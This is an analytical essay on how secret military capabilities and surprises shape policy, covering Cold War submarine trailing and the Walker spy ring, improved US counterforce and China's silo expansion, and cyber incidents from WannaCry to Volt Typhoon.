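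It was the longest trail of a Yankee up to that time, so it shows the navy at its best. Other Soviet missile submarines reached the open ocean undetected. In October 1986 USS *Augusta*, while trailing a Soviet attack submarine in the North Atlantic, reportedly collided with a missile submarine that it had not heard.

### Trailing some and destroying all

During the Cold War, most analysts outside government thought missile submarines were nearly invulnerable, and many came to believe that a country with enough of them had a second-strike capability almost by definition. Long and Green argue that this was a serious mistake. Besides the trailing operations, they cite reported American taps on Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which would have revealed when submarines sailed and what problems they had. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled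 having an attack submarine trailing the Soviet missile boats at sea and being able to do "something quite serious" to that force at short notice.

They also point out that experts had made the same mistake before. In the 1950s most strategists at RAND thought an attack on Soviet nuclear forces was impractical because they believed nobody knew where the Soviet air bases were. The air force knew where many were, partly because American interrogators had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew this, complained in 1960 that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" in front of air force audiences. People who judge a secret capability from public evidence tend to underestimate it.

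Their evidence for mobile land-based missiles is thinner. The Soviet Union deployed a road-mobile ICBM in 1985, and that July President Reagan ordered an urgent program to find and attack such missiles. According to an official history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. Even full success would have left many missiles for retaliation. Censors blacked out the two pages on what the agency achieved. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised the research but noted how often Long and Green use words such as "likely" and "could have". Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, objected that Green, in a later book, attacked a straw-man version of the theory that secure nuclear forces transformed world politics.

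A more serious objection is that trailing some submarines is far easier than destroying all of them at once. The physicist Richard Garwin argued at the time that nobody could covertly trail a whole fleet for long. The *Batfish* patrol allows a rough test of his argument. Only about five of the 34 Yankees, or 15 percent, were on patrol at a time. *Batfish* had firm contact for about 46 of 49 days, or 95 percent of the time. If five American submarines each did as well, and lost contact independently of one another, they would have had all five Yankees in contact at once 77 percent of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). For nearly a quarter of the time, at least one submarine with 16 missiles would have been untracked. With ten Yankees at sea, each trailed equally well, all ten would have been in contact at once 60 percent of the time.

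The attackers would then have had to sink all the submarines at nearly the same moment. A torpedo moving at 60 knots takes ten minutes to travel ten nautical miles, and the target's crew would hear it almost at once. Firing from closer would have shortened that time, but moving closer would have increased the attacker's risk of discovery.

Moscow should not have taken much comfort from this arithmetic. Most of the Yankees were in port, where American missiles could hit them and their own missiles could not reach the United States. A first strike in the early 1970s might therefore have destroyed most or all of the Yankee force, but no American president could have relied on that. The Soviet Union also had more than 1,300 ICBM launchers by then. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any date. Their narrower claim, that American intelligence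 was much better than outsiders believed, holds up well for submarines up to the mid-1970s.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects whole fleets of missile submarines to remain hard to destroy for at least the next 20 years. He argues that algorithms can extract only so much from a noisy ocean full of decoys, and that new sensors will help a country protect its own coastal waters before they help an enemy search them.

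### How Moscow found out

In October 1967 John Walker, a navy warrant officer who needed money, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to spy. He was a watch officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic Fleet's submarine force. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010), the papers he brought included some about American submarines and the next month's settings for a cipher machine. The KGB's station chief, Boris Solomatin, spent two hours with him in person, which no station chief had done with a prospective agent before.

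Walker spied for nearly 18 years and recruited a fellow radioman, his brother and his son. In January 1968 he delivered settings for a newer cipher machine, and later that month North Korea captured one of the machines aboard the American spy ship *Pueblo*. The ring also supplied war plans, operational orders and technical manuals. After Walker's arrest, Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, said the navy had to assume that the Soviets had been reading messages important to submarine operations as they were sent (Wilson and Marcus, 1985, *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached*). He called the damage "very serious" but not "catastrophic".

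American counterintelligence never detected the ring on its own. Walker's former wife told the FBI about him in November 1984, but the agent who interviewed her noticed that she was drinking and decided her account needed no follow-up. A supervisor came across the report a month later during a routine check of inactive files. The FBI arrested Walker on May 20, 1985.

The Soviets had other evidence of American tracking, including collisions. Unofficial estimates are that American and Soviet nuclear submarines collided between 20 and 40 times, and a Soviet crew that hit an American submarine in the open ocean could guess that it had been following them.

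Walker's information seems not to have travelled far within the Soviet government. In 1978, more than ten years after Walker first visited the embassy, the captain of the Yankee that *Batfish* followed was still keeping to a timetable that any follower could learn. His heavy use of sonar may mean he suspected something, but he did not change his schedule. Only a handful of KGB officials handled Walker's material, because wider use could have exposed him. Information held that closely can influence war plans and new designs while doing little to help crews already at sea.

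### Spies or longer-range missiles

Soviet missile submarines became much safer in the 1970s, mainly because the newer ones stayed near home. Later in the decade, Soviet submarines also began to get much quieter. The order of these events helps separate the effect of the spying from other causes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1964 | Moscow orders the R-29, a submarine missile with a range of about 8,000 kilometers |
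| October 1967 | Walker offers his services to the KGB |
| 1973–1974 | The first Delta-class submarines and the R-29 enter service |
| Late 1970s | Soviet naval exercises concentrate more on protecting missile submarines |
| 1978 | The first Victor III, a much quieter attack submarine, enters service |
| Mid-1980s | The Akula class comes close to matching American attack submarines in quietness |
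| May 1985 | The FBI arrests Walker |

The R-29 had about 2.7 times the range of the Yankee's missile, so a Delta could hit American cities from the Barents Sea without crossing the SOSUS barriers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Delta could even stay on alert at its moorings. Missilery.info's *R-29 submarine ballistic missile (RSM-40)* dates the government's order for the missile to September 28, 1964, and NavWeaps also dates the start of design work to that year. Walker's approach came three years later, so he cannot have prompted the development of the R-29, which was the change that mattered most.

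Soviet planners could see without espionage that sending submarines through narrow waters watched by NATO was dangerous. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives three reasons for the move to home waters: longer-range missiles, improving Western antisubmarine methods and an old Soviet preference for defense. Whatever the motives, the R-29 missile served as a hedge against a threat whose extent Moscow did not yet know.

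Espionage better explains how heavily the Soviet navy guarded those waters, which Western analysts called bastions. In its 1975 worldwide exercise, the navy practiced operating far from home and cutting Western sea lanes, but its later exercises concentrated on hunting enemy submarines and protecting its own missile submarines. The shift puzzled American naval intelligence until Walker's arrest revealed how much the Soviets knew about the weakness of their own submarines. Even without espionage, though, a navy that keeps its most valuable submarines near home has good reason to defend them.

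Experts disagreed from the start about why the Soviets made their submarines quieter. Beck, Willenson and Horrock (1985), in *The War Beneath the Seas*, report that Bobby Ray Inman, a former head of the National Security Agency, thought Walker's information might have led the Soviets to build quieter submarines and bring their missile boats home, while others said American detection was so good that the Soviets had little choice but to do so. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, side more with Inman. They write that the spy ring confirmed American fears of countermeasures and that the United States took years to recover some of what it lost.

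The timing is consistent with Walker having had a modest effect on Soviet submarine quieting. American naval engineers had predicted that the Delta-class submarines going to sea in 1976 would be quiet, but they were not, even though Walker had approached the Soviets nine years earlier. Submarines take years to design, so his information could still have contributed to later quieting. But quieting also depended on more careful work in shipyards and on precision milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba, which cut better propellers. Walker probably gave the Soviet navy stronger arguments for spending money on quieting, and perhaps brought it forward by a few years.

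The Soviet response was large and mostly well suited to the problem. The navy built more than 40 Deltas, and in shallow coastal seas the Americans could not use the deep layer of water that carried sound so far. They could still wait outside Soviet ports and follow a Delta as it left. Defending the bastions also tied down Soviet attack submarines that might otherwise have threatened Western shipping. American admirals came to see this as a benefit and planned to send their own submarines north early in a war to keep those Soviet submarines on the defensive. The political scientist Barry Posen, interviewed by Filipoff for *1980s Maritime Strategy Series*, was an early critic of these plans because of their nuclear risks. To be in place before the Soviet boats left port, American submarines would have had to go north during a crisis, when Moscow could have mistaken their arrival for the start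 of an attack.

### When to reveal a secret advantage

Although a secret weapon can win a battle, it cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but has not yet told anyone about it. Green and Long use this example to introduce a practical problem. If a government says it can find enemy submarines, the enemy may not believe it, but if the government proves the claim, the enemy can learn how to hide its submarines.

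Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that in a long peacetime rivalry, a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace it after the rival defeated it, or if the rival would be slow or unable to counter it. The state hides a capability that it could not replace and that the rival could cheaply defeat.

Two examples from the 1980s show the extremes of concealing and revealing a capability. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a program called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. Washington did not hint at it, since Moscow could apparently have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defense communications to show that Moscow was lying.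 The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist the cost and trouble of changing their procedures.

Submarine tracking in the 1960s was similar to CANOPY WING, because the Soviets could have undone much of it with quieter machinery or different patrol habits. By the mid-1980s there was less to protect. In 1985 John Lehman, the secretary of the navy, said that American submarines would attack Soviet missile submarines "in the first five minutes of the war", and in January 1986 Watkins published much the same plan. This fits the theory, but by the time Watkins wrote, the government also knew that Walker had already given much of the secret away, which would have left less reason for secrecy under almost any theory.

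Holmes adds that a government can advertise what it can do while hiding how it does it. Lehman and Watkins, for example, announced the mission but not how they would carry it out. Holmes also warns that extreme secrecy can hurt military performance, since crews who never practice with a system under realistic conditions may use it badly. Secrecy also weakens supervision. Green and Long note that very few officials know about all of their own government's secret programs, and that even in classified war games some capabilities appear only as "magic pixie dust" that players must take on trust. Those players will have trouble judging how a rival might react if it discovered the capabilities.

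The theory implies that a state will often try hardest to hide the advantages its rival could most easily counter, because a single convincing demonstration could prompt the rival to adopt a cheap remedy. It can keep tests out of sight, explain away accidents and avoid boasting. Soviet boasting and the public launch of Sputnik alarmed Americans about Soviet missiles, but no comparable event showed Soviet officials that the United States was following their submarines. They had to rely on spies, collisions and their own pessimism.

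Walker's arrest in 1985 was a sudden, public shock, but it struck the United States, the country with the advantage. The government responded within weeks. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, ordered a 10 percent cut in the number of people with access to secret information, then 4.3 million, and Lehman asked Congress to restore the death penalty for espionage. These measures were meant to protect American secrets, which would have made a future Soviet discovery less likely. The navy did not release even a heavily censored report of the *Batfish* patrol until 2000, for a museum exhibition, nine years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

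## Better targeting since the Cold War and China's new silos

After the Cold War, the United States cut its nuclear arsenal but made the remaining weapons much better at destroying other countries' missiles. No single event revealed the change. Russia nevertheless developed new kinds of weapons, and China began the largest expansion in its nuclear history, although experts disagree about how far either country was reacting to American counterforce. In 2021 American analysts found China's new missile silos, and the United States had to decide how to respond to the buildup.

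### Better aim against fewer targets

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press brought the trend to wide attention. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to argue that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", meaning that a first strike could conceivably destroy all of Russia's and China's long-range nuclear weapons. American weapons had steadily improved, Russia's force had decayed, and China was modernizing very slowly. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) pointed out that they had used the same models with which Cold War analysts had shown that a disarming strike was hopeless.

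Hardening, concealment and large numbers had all become less reliable protection for nuclear forces. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which summarizes a 2017 article by Lieber and Press, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If each warhead's chances are independent, aiming two at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 silos intact in 1985 and about 2 in 2017. Hiding had become harder too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send their data to commanders much faster. Arms control had also reduced the number of targets an attacker would have to hit.

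The 2006 argument drew immediate criticism. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a post on the specialist blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, called primacy a poorly defined and elusive goal. Lieber and Press had themselves written that only a surprise attack in peacetime had a reasonable chance of success, and that a strike on an alerted Russian force would probably fail. That exception is large, because a president would be most tempted to strike during a crisis, when Russian forces would probably be on alert. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues' *New Era or New Error?* (2019) objected that the 2017 article gave no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. If they are right, the new era of counterforce mostly threatens America's rivals.

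### A new fuze in an old warhead

One of the largest improvements in targeting came from a program that looked like maintenance. In 2009 the U.S. Navy began receiving refurbished versions of the W76, a 100-kiloton submarine warhead and the most numerous in the American arsenal. The program was meant to keep the warhead in service for decades longer, but it also replaced the fuze, which determines when the warhead explodes.

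Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, explain how the new fuze lets many near misses destroy a silo without making the missile more accurate. A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes anywhere inside a dome-shaped space above the silo. The old fuze went off at a fixed height, so a warhead flying slightly long passed over the dome and exploded beyond it. The new fuze measures its altitude 60 to 80 kilometers up, before air resistance matters much. If the warhead is higher than expected, it will land long, so the fuze sets it off earlier, inside the dome. Planners also aim slightly past the silo, because the fuze can correct for a warhead that flies long.

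The table uses the article's chances of success for each warhead. The numbers of surviving silos follow from the article's count of 136 Russian silos, with two working warheads aimed at each.

| Pressure the silo can withstand | Fuze | Chance that one warhead destroys it | Silos left out of 136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pounds per square inch | Old | About 50% | 34 |
| 10,000 pounds per square inch | New | 86% | 3 |
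| 2,000 pounds per square inch | Old | 83% | 4 |
| 2,000 pounds per square inch | New | 99% | 0 |

The article's main claim is that the new fuze roughly tripled the killing power of American ballistic missiles. That figure applies to the hardest silos, where three warheads with the old fuze would have an 87.5 percent chance of success, about the same as one with the new fuze. The gain is smaller against silos that can withstand only 2,000 pounds per square inch, which, according to the article, is the actual strength of almost all hardened targets. American planners assume that Russian silos are of the hardest kind, so by their standards the share of submarine warheads that could destroy a hard target rose from about 20 percent to 100 percent.

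These calculations also leave out warhead failures. At the 15 percent failure rate that Podvig assumed for Soviet missiles, about 10 of the hardest silos would survive instead of 3. Destroying silos also would not disarm Russia, which might realistically get 400 to 500 submarine warheads to sea by the article's estimate. The article's scenario for a disarming strike therefore includes warheads setting fire to 8,000 square miles of forest to destroy mobile missiles, and hundreds of ship-based interceptors that the United States could have by 2030 to 2040. The claim about silos is much better supported than the suggestion that a first strike could succeed.

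According to Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017), the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds American warheads, maintained that the refurbished W76 had no new military capabilities. The Obama administration had promised in 2010 not to add any, so officials had good reason to describe the new fuze that way. But Pentagon budget documents for fiscal 2016 credited the fuze with adding "an efficient hard target kill capability". George Nanos, the admiral in charge of the navy's missile program, had written in a published article in 1997 that a new fuze would let the W76 meet the original requirement for destroying hard targets.

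The improvement was therefore public for twenty years before it caused much alarm. Kristensen and colleagues think policymakers outside the U.S. government, and probably inside it too, missed it because it looked minor to anyone without technical training. Foreign specialists may have paid more attention. In response to critics who feared that open discussion would provoke a buildup, Lieber and Press say that Russian and Chinese defense analysts watch American capabilities closely.

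### Russia and missile defense

Russia's best-documented complaint was about missile defense. Even a few interceptors could matter after a first strike, because they would only have to stop the missiles that survived it. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defenses since 1972. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared itself no longer bound by the START II treaty, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

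Russia then developed unusual ways of delivering warheads. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. The Atlantic Council's *Russia's Exotic Nuclear Weapons* (2020) suggests other possible purposes: carrying out limited nuclear strikes during a war, keeping Russia's arms industry employed or advertising its exports.

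The new fuze attracted attention in Moscow after the 2017 article appeared. *U.S. Nuclear Warheads' Scary Modernization*, a commentary from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Russian think tank, raised the concern that Russia might "optimize" its procedures for responding to an attack. Russian radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning in 2017, and an officer who expects the silos to be destroyed has reason to launch quickly. Faster launch procedures are inexpensive and hard for outsiders to see, but they make a launch on a false alarm more likely.

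### What drove China's expansion

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*). By 2026 it had about 620. Since March 2020 it has built 320 silos for solid-fuel ICBMs in three desert fields, and it is adding 30 for an older liquid-fuel missile. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) call this the largest expansion ever of the Chinese arsenal and doubt that any single event caused it.

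Zhang argues that Chinese leaders have always sized their nuclear force against whichever country they considered the main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped adding to its arsenal, even though it could barely retaliate against the United States, then almost an ally. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as the main enemy. It set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16, mainly because it worried that American counterforce and missile defenses threatened its small arsenal.

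Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, disagrees about the main cause. He acknowledges that American improvements worried Chinese planners, but thinks they were too gradual and predictable to explain such a sudden expansion. China did not build up on this scale after President Reagan announced a plan for space-based missile defenses in 1983, or after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The 1983 comparison is weak if Zhang is right about who the enemy was, but the 2002 one is stronger, because the withdrawal was public and directly relevant to China's ability to retaliate, yet the silos came 18 years later. The Carnegie Endowment's *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (2020) also found it unclear how much of the increase in China's anxiety was due to missile defense.

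Zhao also says silos are a poor answer to missile defense, because maneuvering warheads or decoys would get past interceptors more cheaply. But he concedes that having many silos can help against a disarming strike, and their location and spacing support that explanation for building them. They lie deeper inside China than nearly all its other ICBM bases, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, and about three kilometers apart. At two warheads per silo, attacking all 320 would take 640 warheads, about half the number the United States had deployed on ballistic missiles in 2017. Even empty silos would use up American warheads, as the shelters in Carter's plan for the MX would have used up Soviet ones.

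But the silos would not protect the missiles for long. If the silos were as strong as the United States assumes Russian silos are, two working warheads with the new fuze aimed at each one would destroy all but about 6 of them. Silos make more sense if China can launch its missiles before the warheads arrive, and the Pentagon believes China is preparing to do so. China had probably put five early-warning satellites in orbit by early 2025, and its missile troops practice launching on warning. Kristensen and colleagues note that these preparations don't prove a formal change of policy.

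Zhao's other evidence is harder to interpret. Shortly before the silos became known, senior Chinese specialists still argued that modest improvements would be enough, and many privately said afterward that they did not understand the military reason for the buildup. This suggests top leaders made the decision, but it doesn't explain why. Beijing also denied any significant expansion, and state media dismissed the silos as windmills. Zhao thinks a government responding to American weapons would have said so and put pressure on Washington. But a government worried about its small arsenal might also keep quiet until it had built a larger one, and Zhao himself says the denials bought time.

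Xi Jinping's actions are better evidence of political causes. Within weeks of becoming party leader in 2012, he told the missile force to become "powerful", a word his predecessors had rarely used for it. He made it a full military service in 2015. In March 2021 he called for China to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence, a word missing from the five-year plan drafted months earlier. Zhao links this urgency to rapidly worsening relations with the West, and reports that in 2020 the Ministry of State Security advised preparing for armed confrontation with the United States. Xi apparently expected a larger arsenal to make Washington more cautious in general, whether or not it improved China's ability to retaliate.

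Status alone explains little of the buildup, because it was a motive long before the buildup began. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that China would not count as a major power without its nuclear weapons, and his successors made similar statements while keeping the arsenal small. A possible war over Taiwan explains China's regional missiles better than its silos. The number of launchers for the DF-26, a mobile missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead as far as Guam, grew from 18 in 2018 to about 300. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, find growing fear among Chinese strategists that the United States would use nuclear weapons in a limited way in a regional war. They also find a growing belief that American non-nuclear weapons threaten China's nuclear forces, but only limited evidence that China has changed its strategy of retaliation.

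Most likely, concern about survivability created the demand for a larger force, and Xi decided its size and how fast China would build it. American counterforce had been improving for decades before he took power, and China had put up with the risk. The Chinese leadership and its view of the United States changed around 2012.

### Silos in satellite photographs

The first public evidence of the silo fields came from researchers outside government. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute used commercial satellite images to identify about 120 silos under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province. Builders had covered many of the excavations with domes, which analysts recognized because China had used similar ones at a missile training site. In July Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang.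 In August Roderick Lee of the U.S. Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute identified a third, in Inner Mongolia.

The discovery had some features of a focusing event. It was sudden and alarming, and it produced pictures that newspapers could print. But officials knew of the danger before the public did. After the second discovery, U.S. Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, remarked that the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along.

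That summer China also tested a weapon that went around the world before releasing a hypersonic glider, a vehicle that maneuvers through the atmosphere toward its target. The weapon flew about 40,000 kilometers in more than 100 minutes and came close to hitting the target. The *Financial Times* revealed the test in October. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then said in a television interview that it was very close to a Sputnik moment.

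The comparison to Sputnik was apt in one respect. Both flights took an unfamiliar route into space and showed that a rival's engineers were better than many Americans had assumed. The military effect was much smaller in 2021. Sputnik's rocket was also the first Soviet ICBM, whereas China had already been able to hit American cities for decades. An orbital weapon could evade American missile defenses, but the United States had not designed those to stop a Chinese attack. The silos affected American war plans more directly because they added hundreds of targets.

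### How the United States responded

Official expectations changed quickly, as the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on the Chinese military show.

| Report | Chinese warheads at the time | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within a decade |
| 2021 | – | 700 by 2027 and 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
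| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

By the Pentagon's count, China doubled its arsenal in about two years, not ten. Some of that apparent growth may be due to a starting figure that was too low, since Zhang estimates that China had 290 warheads in 2019. According to the latest official estimate, in the report released on December 23, 2025, the stockpile remained in the low 600s through 2024 because production had slowed. To reach 1,000 by 2030, China would have to add more than 60 warheads a year.

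American policy changed more slowly. In October 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that existing plans to replace aging missiles, submarines and bombers were necessary but not sufficient against both Russia and China. That December Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which the Biden administration had tried to cancel. In 2024 President Biden approved new guidance for using nuclear weapons, with more emphasis on China and on deterring several nuclear rivals at once. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a defense, later named Golden Dome, against missiles from any country, including China and Russia. That July Congress provided about $25 billion for missile defense.

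Deployed forces changed least. The New START treaty limited the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026. The United States can quickly exceed that number by loading more warheads onto its submarine missiles. In 2017 each carried an average of four or five of the smaller warheads and had room for eight, and hundreds more were in storage. Choi (2026), in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also put China's total at 620 in June 2026.

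The 2021 discoveries seem to have changed the public debate more than what officials knew. The Pentagon was already projecting in 2020 that China's arsenal would double, and the construction could have led it to raise its forecast in November 2021 even if no one had published photographs. But Congress and the press could now point to specific construction sites as well as a projection. The discoveries' effect on policy is hard to separate from that of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, because most of the new measures came after the invasion and their supporters usually cited both China and Russia.

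Some of the alarm went beyond the evidence. Officials spoke of China matching the United States, but the 1,500 warheads the Pentagon once projected would be less than half the American stockpile, and the Pentagon dropped that projection after 2022. A silo can also be empty or faulty. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that would not open properly. The Pentagon now says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the 320 new silos, but Kristensen and colleagues have searched commercial images without finding widespread loading. They can reproduce the Pentagon's total of more than 600 warheads only by assigning as many as 160 of them to the new silos.

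### Planning for the worst

Nuclear planners have unusual reasons to respond to trends. They have to prepare for a first strike, which has never happened, and can't wait for one before they start. They also judge a rival largely by what its weapons could do, so they treat a more accurate warhead as a greater threat even while relations are good. Russia, China and the United States all expanded or redesigned their forces after 2002 without suffering a nuclear attack. Few agencies that deal with floods or epidemics could point to comparable preparations made before a disaster.

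Worst-case planning has not made these responses timely. For decades China accepted a force that could barely reach the United States, and its own specialists still called that force adequate after crews had started digging the silos. It took a new leader to overrule them. The U.S. government had the technical knowledge, but the most expensive measures came two to four years after the silos became public.

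Expecting a Chinese buildup has not made American forecasts accurate either. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the Pentagon's count for that year. China outpaced only the recent estimates, though *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) reports that General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, said in 2025 that it had outpaced every previous American one. Because planners had expected a buildup for so long, their forecasts were too high for thirty years, and when it came they underestimated its speed.

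Each side's precautions can also look to the other like preparations for an attack. Zhang expects the size of China's force to depend heavily on which missile defenses and counterforce weapons the United States builds, and American officials cite the size of China's force when they ask for those weapons.

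## Cyber intrusions and the predicted "cyber Pearl Harbor"

For thirty-five years, American officials and experts have warned of a surprise cyberattack that would shock the country as Pearl Harbor did. No such attack has come. Criminals and foreign states have carried out many smaller intrusions, and the United States has strengthened its defenses gradually. The intrusions that worry officials most, by a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon, have caused no known disruption. The group appears to be preparing for an attack that may never happen, as a government does when it builds up counterforce.

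### An attack that was always about to happen

In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau told a congressional committee that poorly protected computers were an "electronic Pearl Harbor" waiting to happen. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, used the same phrase later in the decade. Leon Panetta, the secretary of defense, gave the best-known version in a speech in New York in October 2012. He described attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating city water supplies and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said such attacks could together amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor".

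Panetta was also trying to get a bill passed that would set security standards for privately owned infrastructure. A minority in the Senate had blocked it in August, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed the standards as a burden on business. Senators blocked the bill again five weeks after the speech, and in February 2013 President Obama ordered officials to write voluntary standards instead. Even a vivid warning from a secretary of defense had not been enough to change the law.

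The communication scholars Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton traced the analogy from 1991 to 2016 in *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019). They found that its meaning hardly changed and that it nearly always referred to catastrophic physical damage. Government officials did the most to spread the idea, and journalists repeated their claims uncritically. The warnings were often vague about who would attack and often lacked evidence.

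Russia attacked the 2016 presidential election with stolen emails and social media propaganda. In C4ISRNET's *Is 'Pearl Harbor' still a valid cyber metaphor?*, Lawson and Middleton argue that continued talk of a cyber Pearl Harbor could make it harder to recognize other threats. Their argument resembles Schelling's "poverty of expectations". It is hard to prove because American agencies knew about much of the Russian activity at the time, and the Obama administration hesitated partly for fear of seeming to take sides in the election.

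*Beyond Cyber-Doom*, an earlier essay from the Mercatus Center, goes further and calls such scenarios unrealistic. That claim is too strong for the attacks themselves, since hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015. But the utilities restored power within hours, and no cyberattack has yet come close to the scale Panetta described.

### WannaCry and Colonial Pipeline

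Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It caused the first two incidents in the table.

| | WannaCry, May 2017 | Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Volt Typhoon, disclosed 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit | North Korea, according to the United States and Britain | A criminal group | China, according to the United States and its allies |
| Earlier warning | Microsoft had issued a fix two months before, and British officials had told hospitals to install it | Government auditors had criticized oversight of pipelines in 2018 | General warnings about Chinese hacking |
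| Harm | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries; an estimated 19,000 canceled appointments in English health care | The main fuel pipeline to the East Coast shut for about five days; a ransom of $4.4 million | No known disruption |
| Response | £150 million over three years for computer security in English health care | Mandatory rules for pipelines within three weeks; a national reporting law in 2022 | An FBI operation, public advisories and more authority over ports |

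WannaCry spread across the world in a day, but a British researcher halted it within hours, partly by luck. The United States did not publicly blame North Korea until December, seven months later and long after the disruption had ended. Cybersecurity funding for the health service in England after the attack came to about £50 million a year, for a service that cost more than £100 billion a year.

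The Colonial shutdown came closer to being a focusing event. Officials and the public learned of it within about a day, and television crews could film drivers lining up at gas stations that had no fuel. The company had closed the pipeline as a precaution, and panic buying made the shortage worse. The Transportation Security Administration had been responsible for pipeline security since the early 2000s but had relied on voluntary guidelines. It already had the legal power to issue requirements, so it could move quickly. Three weeks after the shutdown, it ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks, and in July it ordered them to adopt specific protections.

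A rule for other industries needed a new law, which Congress passed in 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to concerns raised by Colonial and by SolarWinds, a Russian spying operation discovered in late 2020. Fears of cyberattacks linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine added urgency. The law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defense, issues a final rule. CISA missed its legal deadline and then aimed for September 2026. On November 10, five and a half years after the pipeline shut down, the rule was still awaiting White House review, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*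 (Mascellino, 2026).

### Volt Typhoon's preparations

On May 24, 2023, Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four close allies disclosed that Volt Typhoon had been entering American infrastructure networks since mid-2021. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) lists victims in communications, utilities, transportation and other sectors, both on the mainland and on Guam, which has major American bases. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

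American agencies were more confident by February 2024, when they said the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Joyce (2024), a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, told Congress that the intruders were preparing for disruption, not stealing information. The disruption would most likely come during a war over Taiwan.

The government's response was fairly small. The FBI removed malware from hundreds of routers that the group had hijacked to hide its activity, and President Biden gave the Coast Guard more power to require cyber protections at ports. Congress set no new security standards for water utilities.

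Experts disagree about how well these efforts worked. In 2025 a National Security Agency official said the group had failed to keep its access to critical infrastructure, according to HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was 'Not Successful' at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*. But Dragos, a company that investigates intrusions at utilities, reported that the group had kept attacking them through 2025, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Dragos expected that some of the breaches would never be discovered.

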